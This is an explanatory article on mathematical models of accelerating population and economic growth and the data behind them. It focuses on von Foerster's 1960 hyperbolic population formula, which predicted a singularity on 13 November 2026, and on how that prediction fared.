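# Mathematical models of accelerating innovation and population growth, and the case for a near-term singularity

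## What the models try to explain, and what a finite-time singularity is

Over the past twelve thousand years the world's population and economy have grown enormously, and for most of that time the growth rate itself tended to rise. Since 1960 physicists, economists and demographers have tried to describe this acceleration with a few fairly simple equations, most of which express a feedback between people and inventions. Some of these equations, extended forward, reach infinity on a definite date, often in the first half of the twenty-first century. The best known date is 13 November 2026, which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated for world population in 1960. Although nobody expects an infinite number of people, some writers read such dates as a sign that a technological singularity is coming, a period of technical change so fast that past trends and experience no longer guide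 expectations.

The observation behind all this concerns doubling times. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, compiled a long series for gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services produced in the world in a year, adjusted for prices. If output grew steadily between the dates in his series, its doubling times were roughly these:

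| Starting year | GWP (billion 1990 dollars) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1.6 | 6,000 |
| 1 CE | 78 | 1,100 |
| 1500 | 274 | 260 |
| 1820 | 741 | 60 |
| 1950 | 5,318 | 15 |
| 2000 | 36,806 | 19 |

The doubling time fell unevenly. In Roodman's figures, output did not grow from 200 to 500 CE and dipped in the fourteenth century, and the doubling time has not shortened since the mid-twentieth century.

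Population departed from the pattern more sharply. According to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023), world population took nearly seven centuries to double from 0.25 to 0.5 billion, which it reached in the mid-sixteenth century, but only 37 years, from 1950 to 1987, to double from 2.5 to 5 billion. The growth rate peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the early 1960s and has since halved. United Nations projections imply a doubling time of about a century by the 2080s. A long-run model therefore has to account for an acceleration that lasted thousands of years and, at least for population, its end within living memory.

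### Kinds of growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage, though people often use the term for any fast growth. A town that gains 2 percent every year grows exponentially and doubles every 35 years, whatever its size. If a town of 10,000 instead gains 1,000 inhabitants every year, it grows linearly, and its first doubling takes 10 years, its second 20 and its third 40. World population has followed neither pattern, because its percentage growth rate rose for centuries and then, from the 1960s, fell.

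Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself rises over time. Double-exponential growth is a milder form, in which the percentage rate grows exponentially, for example from 1 percent a year now to 2 percent in a century and 4 percent in two centuries. The quantity grows ever faster but remains finite at every date. Roodman points out that the demographer Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology has solutions of this kind.

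Hyperbolic growth is more extreme. Size varies as an inverse power of the time left before a particular date, called the critical date or t_c. In the simplest case, size equals a constant divided by the years left, so a population is ten times as large 10 years before the critical date as it was 100 years before it. At the critical date the equation gives an infinite size, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

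A small change in a growth rule can determine whether it produces a finite-time singularity. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* gives two examples from the roboticist Hans Moravec. If the growth rate equals one plus the logarithm of size, growth is double-exponential and there is no critical date. If it equals one plus the square of that logarithm, the solution reaches infinity in finite time. The two rules could look much alike over a short run of data.

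### The general equation

One equation covers linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth, and many of the models reduce to it or to a close relative:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the population or the economy, dy/dt is the amount it adds per year, and s is a positive constant that sets the pace. The exponent B is the scale effect. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B. Doubling y therefore doubles the growth rate if B = 1 and raises it by about 41 percent if B = 0.5.

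To solve the equation for B above zero, consider the quantity y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. Under the equation it falls by the same amount, s·B, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date, and when y^(−B) is zero, y is infinite. If y starts at y₀, the wait is y₀^(−B)/(s·B) years. Written in terms of the critical date, the solution is

y = [s·B·(t_c − t)]^(−1/B)

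Putting this back into the expression for the growth rate makes s drop out and leaves a rule that is worth remembering:

growth rate = 1 / (B × years left before t_c)

Suppose 100 years are left. With B = 1, the growth rate is 1 percent a year, and size doubles whenever the time left halves, because the two are inversely proportional. The first doubling therefore takes 50 years, the next 25 and the next 12.5. Infinitely many doublings fit into the century, since 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on adds up to 100. With B = 0.5, growth starts faster, at 2 percent a year, but accelerates less. Each doubling takes about 29 percent of the time left when it begins, so the first takes about 29 years, the second about 21 and the third about 15.

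The same rule gives the time left before the singularity from the current growth rate and B. A system that grows by 2 percent a year has 50 years left if B is 1, 100 years if B is 0.5 and 5,000 years if B is 0.01. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out that any positive exponent, however small, produces a singularity. But a small exponent can put it thousands of years away, so the case for a near one depends on how large B is and whether it stays the same.

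When B = 0, the growth rate is s at every size y, so growth is exponential. When B is negative, the growth rate falls as size rises. In the long run, size grows roughly as the square of elapsed time if B is −0.5, and linearly if B is −1. In all of these cases, y stays finite at every date.

### Why growth might depend on size

A positive B implies that people affect each other's growth. Exponential growth needs no contact between the parts of a population, as Roodman explains, because two countries that each grow by 2 percent a year also grow by 2 percent combined. But under hyperbolic growth with B = 1, two equally large societies that had developed apart would each grow twice as fast once they joined, so something that helps both must pass between them.

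Most of the models attribute accelerating growth to inventions. More people make more inventions, and inventions such as better crops or tools let the land support more people, who go on to invent more. Johansen and Sornette derive the general equation in a related way. They start with the logistic equation, in which a population grows until it reaches a fixed carrying capacity, the largest number its surroundings can support. They then let the carrying capacity rise with population, because people clear land, burn fuel and develop vaccines. If the carrying capacity rises faster than people fill it, it stops limiting growth, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

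The feedback is strong because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up, while a field or a loom can serve only so many people at a time. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) cites Thomas Jefferson's comparison of passing on an idea to lighting one candle from another, which leaves the first no dimmer. VoxEU's *New ideas about new ideas* gives the example of a chemical formula that saves children's lives and becomes no scarcer as more children benefit.

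Because ideas are nonrival, a firm can double the output of a computer factory by building a second one with the same number of workers and machines, without reinventing the computer. Doubling the physical inputs is enough to double output, so doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. The doubled labour, capital and skills double output, and the doubled technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation can add four units to each input, where the first added one. Every input triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. The growth rate has risen even though people have not become thriftier or cleverer. This feedback would not have started if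 technology had stayed fixed or had grown at a rate set from outside the economy.

For population to take part in the feedback, extra output has to lead to extra people. Economists call this a Malthusian regime, after Thomas Malthus, when income per person also stays about the same. Roodman describes most of history this way, with better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep leading to larger populations at much the same standard of living. Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested the idea statistically for the centuries up to 1500 CE and estimated that better technology and more productive land had effects on income per person not significantly different from zero. There may still have been a small effect, but the result is consistent with the gains going mostly into population growth. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined nonrival ideas with the Malthusian regime and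 derived a growth rate proportional to population, the case B = 1.

The Malthusian regime has since ended in most of the world. Roodman notes that over the last century or so, women in most countries have had fewer children while material living standards have risen for many. In this demographic transition, death rates and then birth rates fall as societies become richer, which ends rapid population growth. Higher output then no longer leads to more people, but it can still lead to more invention, because a richer world can pay for more research even with a stable population. Roodman therefore prefers to model GWP.

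### The mathematical and the technological singularity

The word "singularity" entered this subject from two directions. One is the mathematical property described above. The other goes back at least to a tribute to John von Neumann that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958. Ulam recalled a conversation about technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Since then the term has gathered so many senses that Sandberg counts nine:

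| Meaning | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones come into being |
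| Prediction horizon | Beyond some point people today cannot foresee events |
| Phase transition | Society or life shifts to a new form of organisation |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, until a crisis |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment it begins to slow |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time |

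Only infinite progress is a mathematical singularity, and Sandberg finds few if any people who think it plausible. The technological singularity as defined at the outset is closest to the prediction horizon, a meaning he traces to a 1993 essay by the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge. The meanings overlap, and Vinge used several, but one kind of singularity could happen without the others, and an inflexion point, where growth starts to slow, is nearly the opposite of an explosion.

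Either singularity could occur without the other. Sandberg sketches a case in which machine intelligence improves at a constant pace. People hardly notice while it is far below the human level, and then it crosses the narrow human range and keeps going. Life might change beyond recognition even though no curve had accelerated. World population is the reverse case. A hyperbola with a critical date fitted it well up to about 1960, and then the growth rate fell, but nobody dates a break in the predictability of human affairs to that decade. An argument from a fitted critical date to a technological singularity therefore also needs a premise about what would keep growth on the curve and how such growth would affect people's lives.

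### What an infinity in an equation means

Physicists do not usually discard an equation because it contains a singularity, so a model that predicts an infinite population or economy on a finite planet need not be discarded for that reason alone. Sandberg observes that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, which mark the limits of the theories without making them useless elsewhere. Johansen and Sornette give the example of a coin spinning to rest on a table. In the idealised equations its rattle quickens without limit as a definite moment approaches, while the real coin rattles faster and faster until it lies flat. Johansen and Sornette read singularities in general as "mathematical idealisations" which signal that some change of regime is near.

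Growth models leave out several things that begin to matter near the critical date. They treat invention as a stream of infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly. Roodman suggests that this may be close enough when growth is 1 percent a year, but not when it is 1 percent an hour. Real inventions take time to adopt, and including such delays removes the infinity, though output could still become extremely large. Limits on energy and natural resources could have a larger effect. When Roodman added a stock of resources that economic activity depletes, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

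Some economists are more critical. Robert Solow, whose growth theory shaped the field, joked that a quantity passing any bound eventually is very different from its doing so "before Christmas". Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen made this objection into a formal test, which Sandberg discusses. They argued that in a plausible account of knowledge, the quantity must not reach infinity in finite time or, traced backwards, hit zero at a finite date. In the general equation, a B above zero fails the forward condition and a B below zero fails the backward one, so only B = 0, which gives exponential growth, passes both. Sandberg replies that so abstract a model shouldn't be required to hold for all time. The backward condition supports him, because it would rule out a model of the last ten thousand years for reaching zero long before people existed.

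The weakness of this defence is that, if the equation stops applying before the critical date, the equation does not show at what point. For population, it stopped applying at a growth rate of about 2 percent a year. For GWP, that point might lie at growth rates far above any yet seen, or the world might already have passed it.

The remaining task is to judge each model by its record, as Sandberg recommends when he ties a model's plausibility to its fit with past and present growth. This requires examining the proposed mechanism, since quite different feedbacks lead to the same curve, and the data used, since figures for early periods are partly guesswork. It also requires comparing the predicted critical date with what population or output did after the model was published.

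## The historical estimates of population and output

Good figures for world population go back only to 1950, when the United Nations estimates begin. Scholars have pieced together earlier figures from scattered evidence, and most estimates of early output multiply those figures by an assumed income per person. Nearly all models of accelerating growth use the same few data series.

### Population

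For dates before 10,000 BCE, many series use three numbers that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 people in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. He calculated each by multiplying an assumed density by an assumed area, which for 300,000 BCE were 0.012 people per square kilometre and 85 million square kilometres.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, called Deevey's numbers "forty year old speculations" and replaced them with two newer estimates, about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE. Roodman doubts that these are better. The first comes from genetic evidence about the size of the breeding population that living people descend from, and other humans may have been alive at the time. The second seems to contain an error, because the population density and area used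 to derive it multiply to nearly 10 million people. Roodman went back to Deevey's numbers because he saw no obvious improvement, but he prefers to start his analysis in 10,000 BCE.

From that date on, the usual source is a 1978 compilation by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer took his figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 CE from it. Compilers like them work from ancient censuses, such as those of China and Rome, and from the number of people a given type of farming can feed. McEvedy and Jones admitted that their early figures were hypothetical, but said, in a passage Roodman quotes, that they had not often just "pulled numbers out of the sky."

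Other compilations give similar figures, and published world totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30 percent. But the economist Brad De Long warned in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) that the closeness of the estimates does not mean that they are correct, "just that they are the same". The compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economic historian Angus Maddison made some population estimates of his own but relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for every date before 1500. A mistake in their 1978 figures would therefore turn up in many later series.

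The most detailed newer compilation is the History Database of the Global Environment, or HYDE, which maps past population and land use. Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, took most of its figures before 1950 from McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and one other compiler, and supplemented them with national and regional sources. They put the uncertainty at 95 to 100 percent either way in 10,000 BCE, 75 percent in 1 CE, 25 percent in 1700, 5 percent in 1900 and 1 percent in 2000. These margins reflect the spread of published estimates and the compilers' own judgement, so they are not statistical confidence intervals. The table sets HYDE beside the series that Kremer assembled, in millions of people:

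| Date | Kremer's series | HYDE, best estimate | HYDE, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 4.4 | under 0.01 to 8.9 |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 19 | 2 to 36 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 232 | 58 to 406 |
| 1700 | 610 | 592 | 444 to 740 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 1,643 | 1,561 to 1,725 |

Kremer's and HYDE's population estimates for 5000 BCE differ almost fourfold, far more than the usual 30 percent. This matters because the models try to explain growth rates. In Kremer's series, population grew by about 0.0045 percent a year from 10,000 to 5000 BCE and by 0.07 percent a year over the next five thousand years, a roughly sixteenfold increase in the growth rate. In HYDE, the rate rose only from 0.03 to 0.05 percent. The size of the early acceleration therefore depends heavily on the population in 5000 BCE, which is poorly known.

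### Output

Maddison spent much of his career estimating world output. His totals cover the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820, 1870, 1913 and more recent dates, in 1990 international dollars, which compare countries by what their money buys rather than by exchange rates. He estimated average income per person at $467 a year in 1 CE, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. Income per person thus rose by about a fifth in fifteen centuries, while population in Kremer's series rose two and a half times, so most of the growth in output came from population growth.

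Before 1 CE, the output figures depend almost entirely on population estimates. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, to get $1.6 billion, the first value in his series. He fills the gaps between Maddison's dates by assuming that average income rose and fell with population. He acknowledges that this can be wrong over short periods. In his series, average income falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

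De Long inferred income per person as far back as 1 million BCE from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when income was higher. Each additional percentage point of annual population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person, and the correlation was strong (an adjusted R² of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect fit). De Long assumed that the same relation held in earlier times. He estimated income at roughly $340 a year when population hardly grew, so growth of 0.1 percent a year would imply about $455.

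De Long then made an allowance for new goods. Maddison valued past production at recent prices, which ignores that nobody in 1800 could buy a telephone or an antibiotic at any price. De Long estimated that three-quarters of world spending in his day went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of different goods, so he raised the growth of income since 1800 by a further factor of four. He did this "somewhat arbitrarily", in his words. World output grows 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 with the allowance and 59-fold without it. De Long published both versions, and a third in which income stays constant before 1500.

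Hanson (2000) thought the method a clever way to fill the gap between about 1500 and 1850, since income before then was nearly constant and population alone gave a reasonable guide to output. Roodman is less convinced, because the relation comes from a time when incomes were pulling away from subsistence and may not hold for the long period when they stayed close to it. Maddison's later estimates for earlier dates also disagree with De Long's. In Maddison's estimates, income falls a little between 1 and 1000 CE and then rises by a quarter by 1500. De Long's method gives a rise from $404 to $494 in the first period and almost no change in the second. Roodman adds that goods also improved between 800 and 1800, so an allowance for better goods that starts in 1800 makes the later acceleration look sharper than it was.

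All of these early output series also assume a Malthusian regime, so fitting a Malthusian model such as Kremer's to them does not test that assumption and adds little evidence beyond the population figures. When De Long republished his paper in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), he wrote that with no data, "we can make data up out of thin air". He reasoned that a well-fed preindustrial population can grow by about 2.5 percent a year, but the world's population grew by only 0.07 percent a year between 5000 BCE and 1345 CE, so most people must have been very poor.

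Skeletons give some independent support for a low and fairly flat income in preindustrial farming societies. Adult men in these societies averaged about 63 inches in height, against 69 inches today, and De Long finds no consistent trend between the beginning of farming and industrialization. Heights can't show whether the income level was $300 or $600, however. Men before farming were also about 69 inches tall, which makes it doubtful that one subsistence figure suits both farmers and the hunter-gatherers before them.

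### What the newest revisions change

A group of researchers has continued Maddison's work since his death as the Maddison Project. *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) covers 169 countries up to 2022 and includes income estimates for 13 countries that go back to centuries before the Industrial Revolution. According to Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), these estimates show pockets of growth before 1820, but the world economy as a whole began to accelerate only after that year. Average income per person then rose by 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020. Bolt and van Zanden's accompanying paper, *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, also examines how the choice of benchmark for comparing countries' incomes biases the estimates for dates before 1940.

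The figures for the ancient world have changed much less. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, which covers 1 CE to 2025 and was last updated in July 2026, still combines the new database with Maddison's own 2010 database. Roodman found the same limitation in an earlier release, which had better histories for Western Europe but no new world totals.

On population, Klein Goldewijk (2025), in *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*, added radiocarbon and archaeological evidence on when and where farming began. Better dates for farming help to estimate where people lived, but they don't directly measure how many there were. Revisions to HYDE matter to more than its direct users, because Our World in Data's *Population* takes its continental totals before 1800 from an earlier version of the database.

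United Nations revisions affect only the estimates since 1950, and they are small compared with the uncertainty about earlier periods. De Long's 1998 table gave a population of 6.27 billion for 2000, while HYDE, which uses the 2008 United Nations revision, gives 6.11 billion, 2.5 percent less. Gronenborn, Hausmann and colleagues (2026), in *Diagram*, give 8.27 billion for 2025. Such revisions can slightly change the measured slowdown of recent decades, but not the long acceleration before it.

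### Two simple ways to fit a model

Researchers have mostly fitted the general equation to these series in one of two ways. The first is to fit a curve of size against date. Taking logarithms of the solution for hyperbolic growth gives

log y = constant − (1/B) × log(t_c − t)

For any chosen critical date, this is the equation of a straight line with slope −1/B, which the researcher can fit by ordinary regression. They try several critical dates and keep the one that gives the best fit.

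The method has two drawbacks. The critical date has to be later than the last observation, because the equation gives no size after t_c. A series that ends in 2000 will therefore yield a critical date after 2000, even if growth has already begun to slow. Errors also carry over from one date to the next. A plague that kills a third of the population lowers the total for generations, but a simple regression treats each low figure as separate evidence, which makes the result look more precise than it is. Roodman notes that papers using this method generally don't report standard errors.

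Kremer used the second method, regressing the average growth rate over each interval between two dates on the size at the start of the interval. In Kremer's series, population grew by 0.25 percent a year from 1500 to 1600, starting from 425 million, and by 0.58 percent a year from 1800 to 1850, starting from 900 million. Population was 2.1 times as large at the start of the later interval and grew 2.3 times as fast, so these two intervals alone would put B at about 1.1. The regression estimates B from all the intervals together. The critical date doesn't have to be chosen in advance, because it follows from the estimates of s and B.

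Growth rates calculated between successive dates are noisy. Kremer's series shows no growth between 1600 and 1650, and a decline between 1300 and 1400. Errors in the data also do more harm when growth is regressed on size. If the figure for 1500 is too high, growth after 1500 will look too slow, and the regression will match that slow growth with an inflated size, which tends to pull the estimate of B down. Using a series with more dates doesn't help if the compiler merely interpolated them, since an interpolated figure looks like an observation but adds no information. That is one reason Roodman left HYDE's population figures out of his series. He also built random shocks into the growth equation to handle errors and uneven intervals more consistently than either simple method does.

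### Why the data look straight on a log-log plot

Much of the intuitive appeal of hyperbolic growth comes from graphs of world output on a logarithmic scale. On such a scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion are evenly spaced. If only the vertical axis is logarithmic, exponential growth appears as a straight line, but world output since 10,000 BCE bends sharply upwards.

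A log-log plot makes the horizontal axis logarithmic too. It shows time as the number of years before a reference date such as 2050, with 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before that date evenly spaced. Hyperbolic growth with a critical date of 2050 then becomes a straight line, and world output looks very close to one. In Roodman's version, which uses 2047 as the reference date, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as small deviations from the line.

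Part of that smoothness comes from the scale. Output in Roodman's series grows 46,000-fold, so an error of a factor of two takes up only about a fifteenth of the graph's height. More importantly, other kinds of accelerating growth also look nearly straight. Suppose an economy grows tenfold between 10,000 and 1,000 years before the reference date, tenfold again up to 100 years before it, and again up to 10 years before it. Within each period it grows at a constant rate, first 0.026 percent a year, then 0.26 percent, then 2.6 percent. The economy lies exactly on a straight line at the four dates that begin or end these periods, and in between it is never more than 1.9 times as large as the line implies. But its growth is exponential apart from two jumps in the rate, and it never reaches a singularity if it keeps growing by 2.6 percent a year.

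The reference date also affects the graph's shape. The next table uses GWP figures from Roodman's series to show the steepness of each stretch of the graph, measured as the number of tenfold rises in output for each tenfold fall in the years left before the reference date. If the graph were a straight line, every number in a column would be the same.

| Period | Reference date 2020 | Reference date 2050 | Reference date 2100 |
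|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 to 1500 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1500 to 1820 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 1820 to 1950 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 1950 to 2000 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

Even with 2050 as the reference date, the slope varies almost threefold, though this is hard to see on the graph. Moving the date hardly changes the ancient part, because a shift of thirty or eighty years is small compared with twelve thousand years. But the stretch since 1950 becomes three times as steep when the date moves from 2020 to 2100, so growth after 1950 seems to lag the trend with the earlier date and outpace it with the later one. At some date in between, the recent data line up with the rest, and anyone who picks that date because it makes the graph look straight has already fitted a critical date by eye.

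Hanson used 2050 as the reference date, a choice he called "somewhat arbitrary". He also drew a second graph of growth rates against size, which needs no reference date. The same data look much noisier in that graph, because a small error in the level of output can greatly change the growth rate between two neighbouring dates.

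## Von Foerster's 1960 equation and the date 13 November 2026

The best-known critical date came from a log-log plot of this kind. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. With two of his students, he plotted two thousand years of population estimates against the time left before a critical date, which he found by least squares instead of by eye. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) concluded that world population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had.

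### Why cooperation might remove the usual limits

Biologists usually assumed that a population grows more slowly as it becomes denser. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food and space, and then their number levels off, following a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his students accepted this for creatures that can't communicate well. Such creatures play something close to a zero-sum game, in which what one eats is lost to the others.

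People can talk to each other and form coalitions. The authors argued that if these coalitions keep merging, the whole population ends up as a single player in a game against nature. Each additional person then makes the coalition more capable, so population growth may reduce hazards and improve living conditions. They cited the growth of cities and, in recent decades, of mass communication as signs of this process.

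To put the idea into an equation, they let the growth rate per person (births minus deaths) rise with population N:

growth rate = a₀·N^(1/k)

This is the general equation with a scale effect B of 1/k. The argument about coalitions is a reason to expect B to be positive, but it doesn't determine how large B should be. Von Foerster and his coauthors called their formula tentative and left a₀ and k to be determined from the data.

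### The fit

A search of the literature gave them 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They discarded figures that seemed to be copies of one another, and they left 1958 itself out of the calculation. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent k was 0.990, give or take 0.009, so B was about 1.01. That is very nearly the simplest case of hyperbolic growth, B = 1. (The article gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left, but its own equation makes it 0.50.)

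The day comes from the decimal in 2026.87, which falls in mid-November. 13 November 2026 is a Friday and also von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error on the critical date was 5.5 years either way, so the data were too imprecise to identify the month, let alone the day.

The curve closely fit the estimates the authors had collected, typically to within about 7 percent, but later compilers put the early population higher. For 1 CE the formula gives 95 million people, against 170 million in Kremer's series and 232 million in HYDE. By 1900 the gap is proportionally much smaller, with 1.48 billion from the formula and a little over 1.6 billion in both series.

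Extended backwards, the formula gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, not far from Deevey's guess of 125,000. It reaches a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and his coauthors reported this with some amusement and explained that their assumption that people communicate loses its meaning so far back.

They also asked how accurately earlier rulers could have estimated the critical date from the population figures available in their own time. Without printing their calculations, they wrote that Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30, and they claimed to be within about 10 years themselves.

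The improvement is less impressive when each error is measured as a fraction of the time left. Charlemagne's estimate would have been made some 1,200 years ahead and Elizabeth's about 430, so each would have missed by about a quarter of the wait. Napoleon's error and the authors' own come to about a seventh. More importantly, the exercise compares each earlier estimate with the date from the full fit. Agreement would show that the early and late data lie on roughly the same curve, but not whether population will stay on it after 1960.

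### What happened after 1960

The next table compares the formula with United Nations population estimates. The last column shows the growth rate the formula implies, which is 0.99 divided by the years left until 13 November 2026.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Growth rate in the formula (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
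| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14 |

For three decades the real population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which he lists with the rest of the exchange in *Papers on World Population*. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts the point at which population fell behind at about 1993. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, a talk by the Canadian mathematician Willms, has it still ahead in 1994. The real and predicted populations were within about 1 percent of each other in those years, so the exact date depends on small differences in the data.

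By then the growth rate had been falling for a generation. The UN's 2022 revision puts its peak at 2.2 percent in 1964, and older figures put it at 2.1 percent in 1968. The delay arose because the real population was growing by around 2 percent a year in the 1960s, while the formula's growth rate was only 1.5 to 1.7 percent. By 1975 the population was 13 percent above the curve. The curve grew faster from about then on, but it took almost twenty years to close the gap. A comparison of totals alone would therefore have made the formula seem to fit well long after the growth rate had stopped rising.

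The historian Alan MacEachern notes that von Foerster's formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). But exponential growth of 2 percent a year, starting from 3 billion in 1960, gives 5.4 billion for 1990 and 6.6 billion for 2000, and both figures are closer to the actual populations than the formula's. The 2 percent rate is easier to choose in hindsight, but the comparison shows that the formula's record up to 1990 is no particular evidence for hyperbolic growth.

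After 2000 the two kinds of growth are easy to tell apart. The formula reaches 8 billion in late 2003. The UN estimates that the real population reached 8 billion on 15 November 2022, when the formula gives 45 billion.

The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026, according to *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, a Slovenian news report written shortly before the date. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference" in a Vienna palace, where they debated whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) cites a UN projection that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline.

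The critical date has shifted as population growth has slowed. With B = 1, the time left is one divided by the growth rate. Growth of 2.2 percent in 1964 implied 45 years and a critical date around 2009, while growth of 0.9 percent in 2023 implied 111 years and a date around 2134. The date moved 125 years later in the space of 59 years, a sign that population no longer follows the hyperbola. Once population stops growing, the formula will give no date.

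### The demographers' objections

The article annoyed demographers from the start. Letters to *Science* called it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". In 1962 Harold Dorn wrote in the same journal that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026). He was wrong about the timing, since world population took more than thirty years to fall behind the forecast.

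One biological objection was that a population's doubling time can't fall below the nine months of a pregnancy. This is correct, but it rules out very little of the curve, because the formula's doubling time doesn't reach nine months until May 2025, when the formula gives a population of 120 billion.

The article's own numbers imply a much tighter limit. According to the article, halving the birth rate would stop population growth, so births were running at about twice the rate of deaths, and the growth rate was about half the birth rate. Under the formula, the growth rate doubles when the time left halves, which happens in 1993. In that year, a world with the 1960 birth rate could have kept up with the formula only if nobody died. Staying on the curve after that would have required women to have more children than in 1960, and more each year.

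The acceleration had actually come mainly from falling death rates. Origo explains that medicine, hygiene and better food supplies allowed more children to survive, while families were not choosing to have more babies. Falling death rates can speed up growth for a long time, but they have to stop falling somewhere above zero. The birth rate then fell too, as cities grew and contraception spread, and for economic reasons that later models try to capture. Because von Foerster and his students combined births and deaths in a single growth rate, their equation could not show that death rates had little further to fall and that birth rates were about to drop.

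They could hardly have seen this in their data. In a *Popular Science* interview quoted in the Slovenian report, the mathematician and biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster's picture was correct just as it stopped being correct, and that nobody knew it at the time. Still, estimating births and deaths separately, as demographers usually did, would at least have raised the question, which an equation for the total population could not do.

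The replies in *Science* carried all three names, but the historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found from von Foerster's papers that von Foerster wrote them alone. He defended both the mathematics and the conclusion. He once sent the editor a withering rebuttal of a letter, learned just before publication that the letter was a joke, and had to rewrite his answer in a hurry. His last reply, in April 1962, was titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

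### Controlling births

Von Foerster and his students expected technology to keep feeding people for at least three more generations, as it had for the previous hundred. They therefore did not expect hunger to stop population growth. In their most quoted line, they predicted that their great-great-grandchildren, instead of starving, would be "squeezed to death".

The alternative was for people to regulate their own numbers. The authors imagined a "peoplo-stat" that would hold world population steady, as a thermostat does temperature. They thought the level mattered less than finding a way to keep it constant. Since people were living longer and nobody was trying to change that, birth rates would have to fall by about half, to an average of slightly more than two children per family.

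They said little about how to achieve this. They mentioned legislation, heavier taxes on large families and emigration into space as ideas others had put forward, but endorsed none of them. MacEachern finds no sign in von Foerster's published or private writings that he favoured coercion. In November 1960 a woman in Nova Scotia wrote to him about unwanted pregnancies, including her own, and argued that overpopulation would soon be under control if women could choose how many children to have. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly, and he kept the letters until his death.

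The world birth rate has fallen by slightly more than half since 1960, about the reduction the article called for. This happened without a worldwide control mechanism, although some governments, especially China's, used coercion. The population is still growing because death rates have also fallen and because the large generations born earlier have been having children.

### A forecast or a warning?

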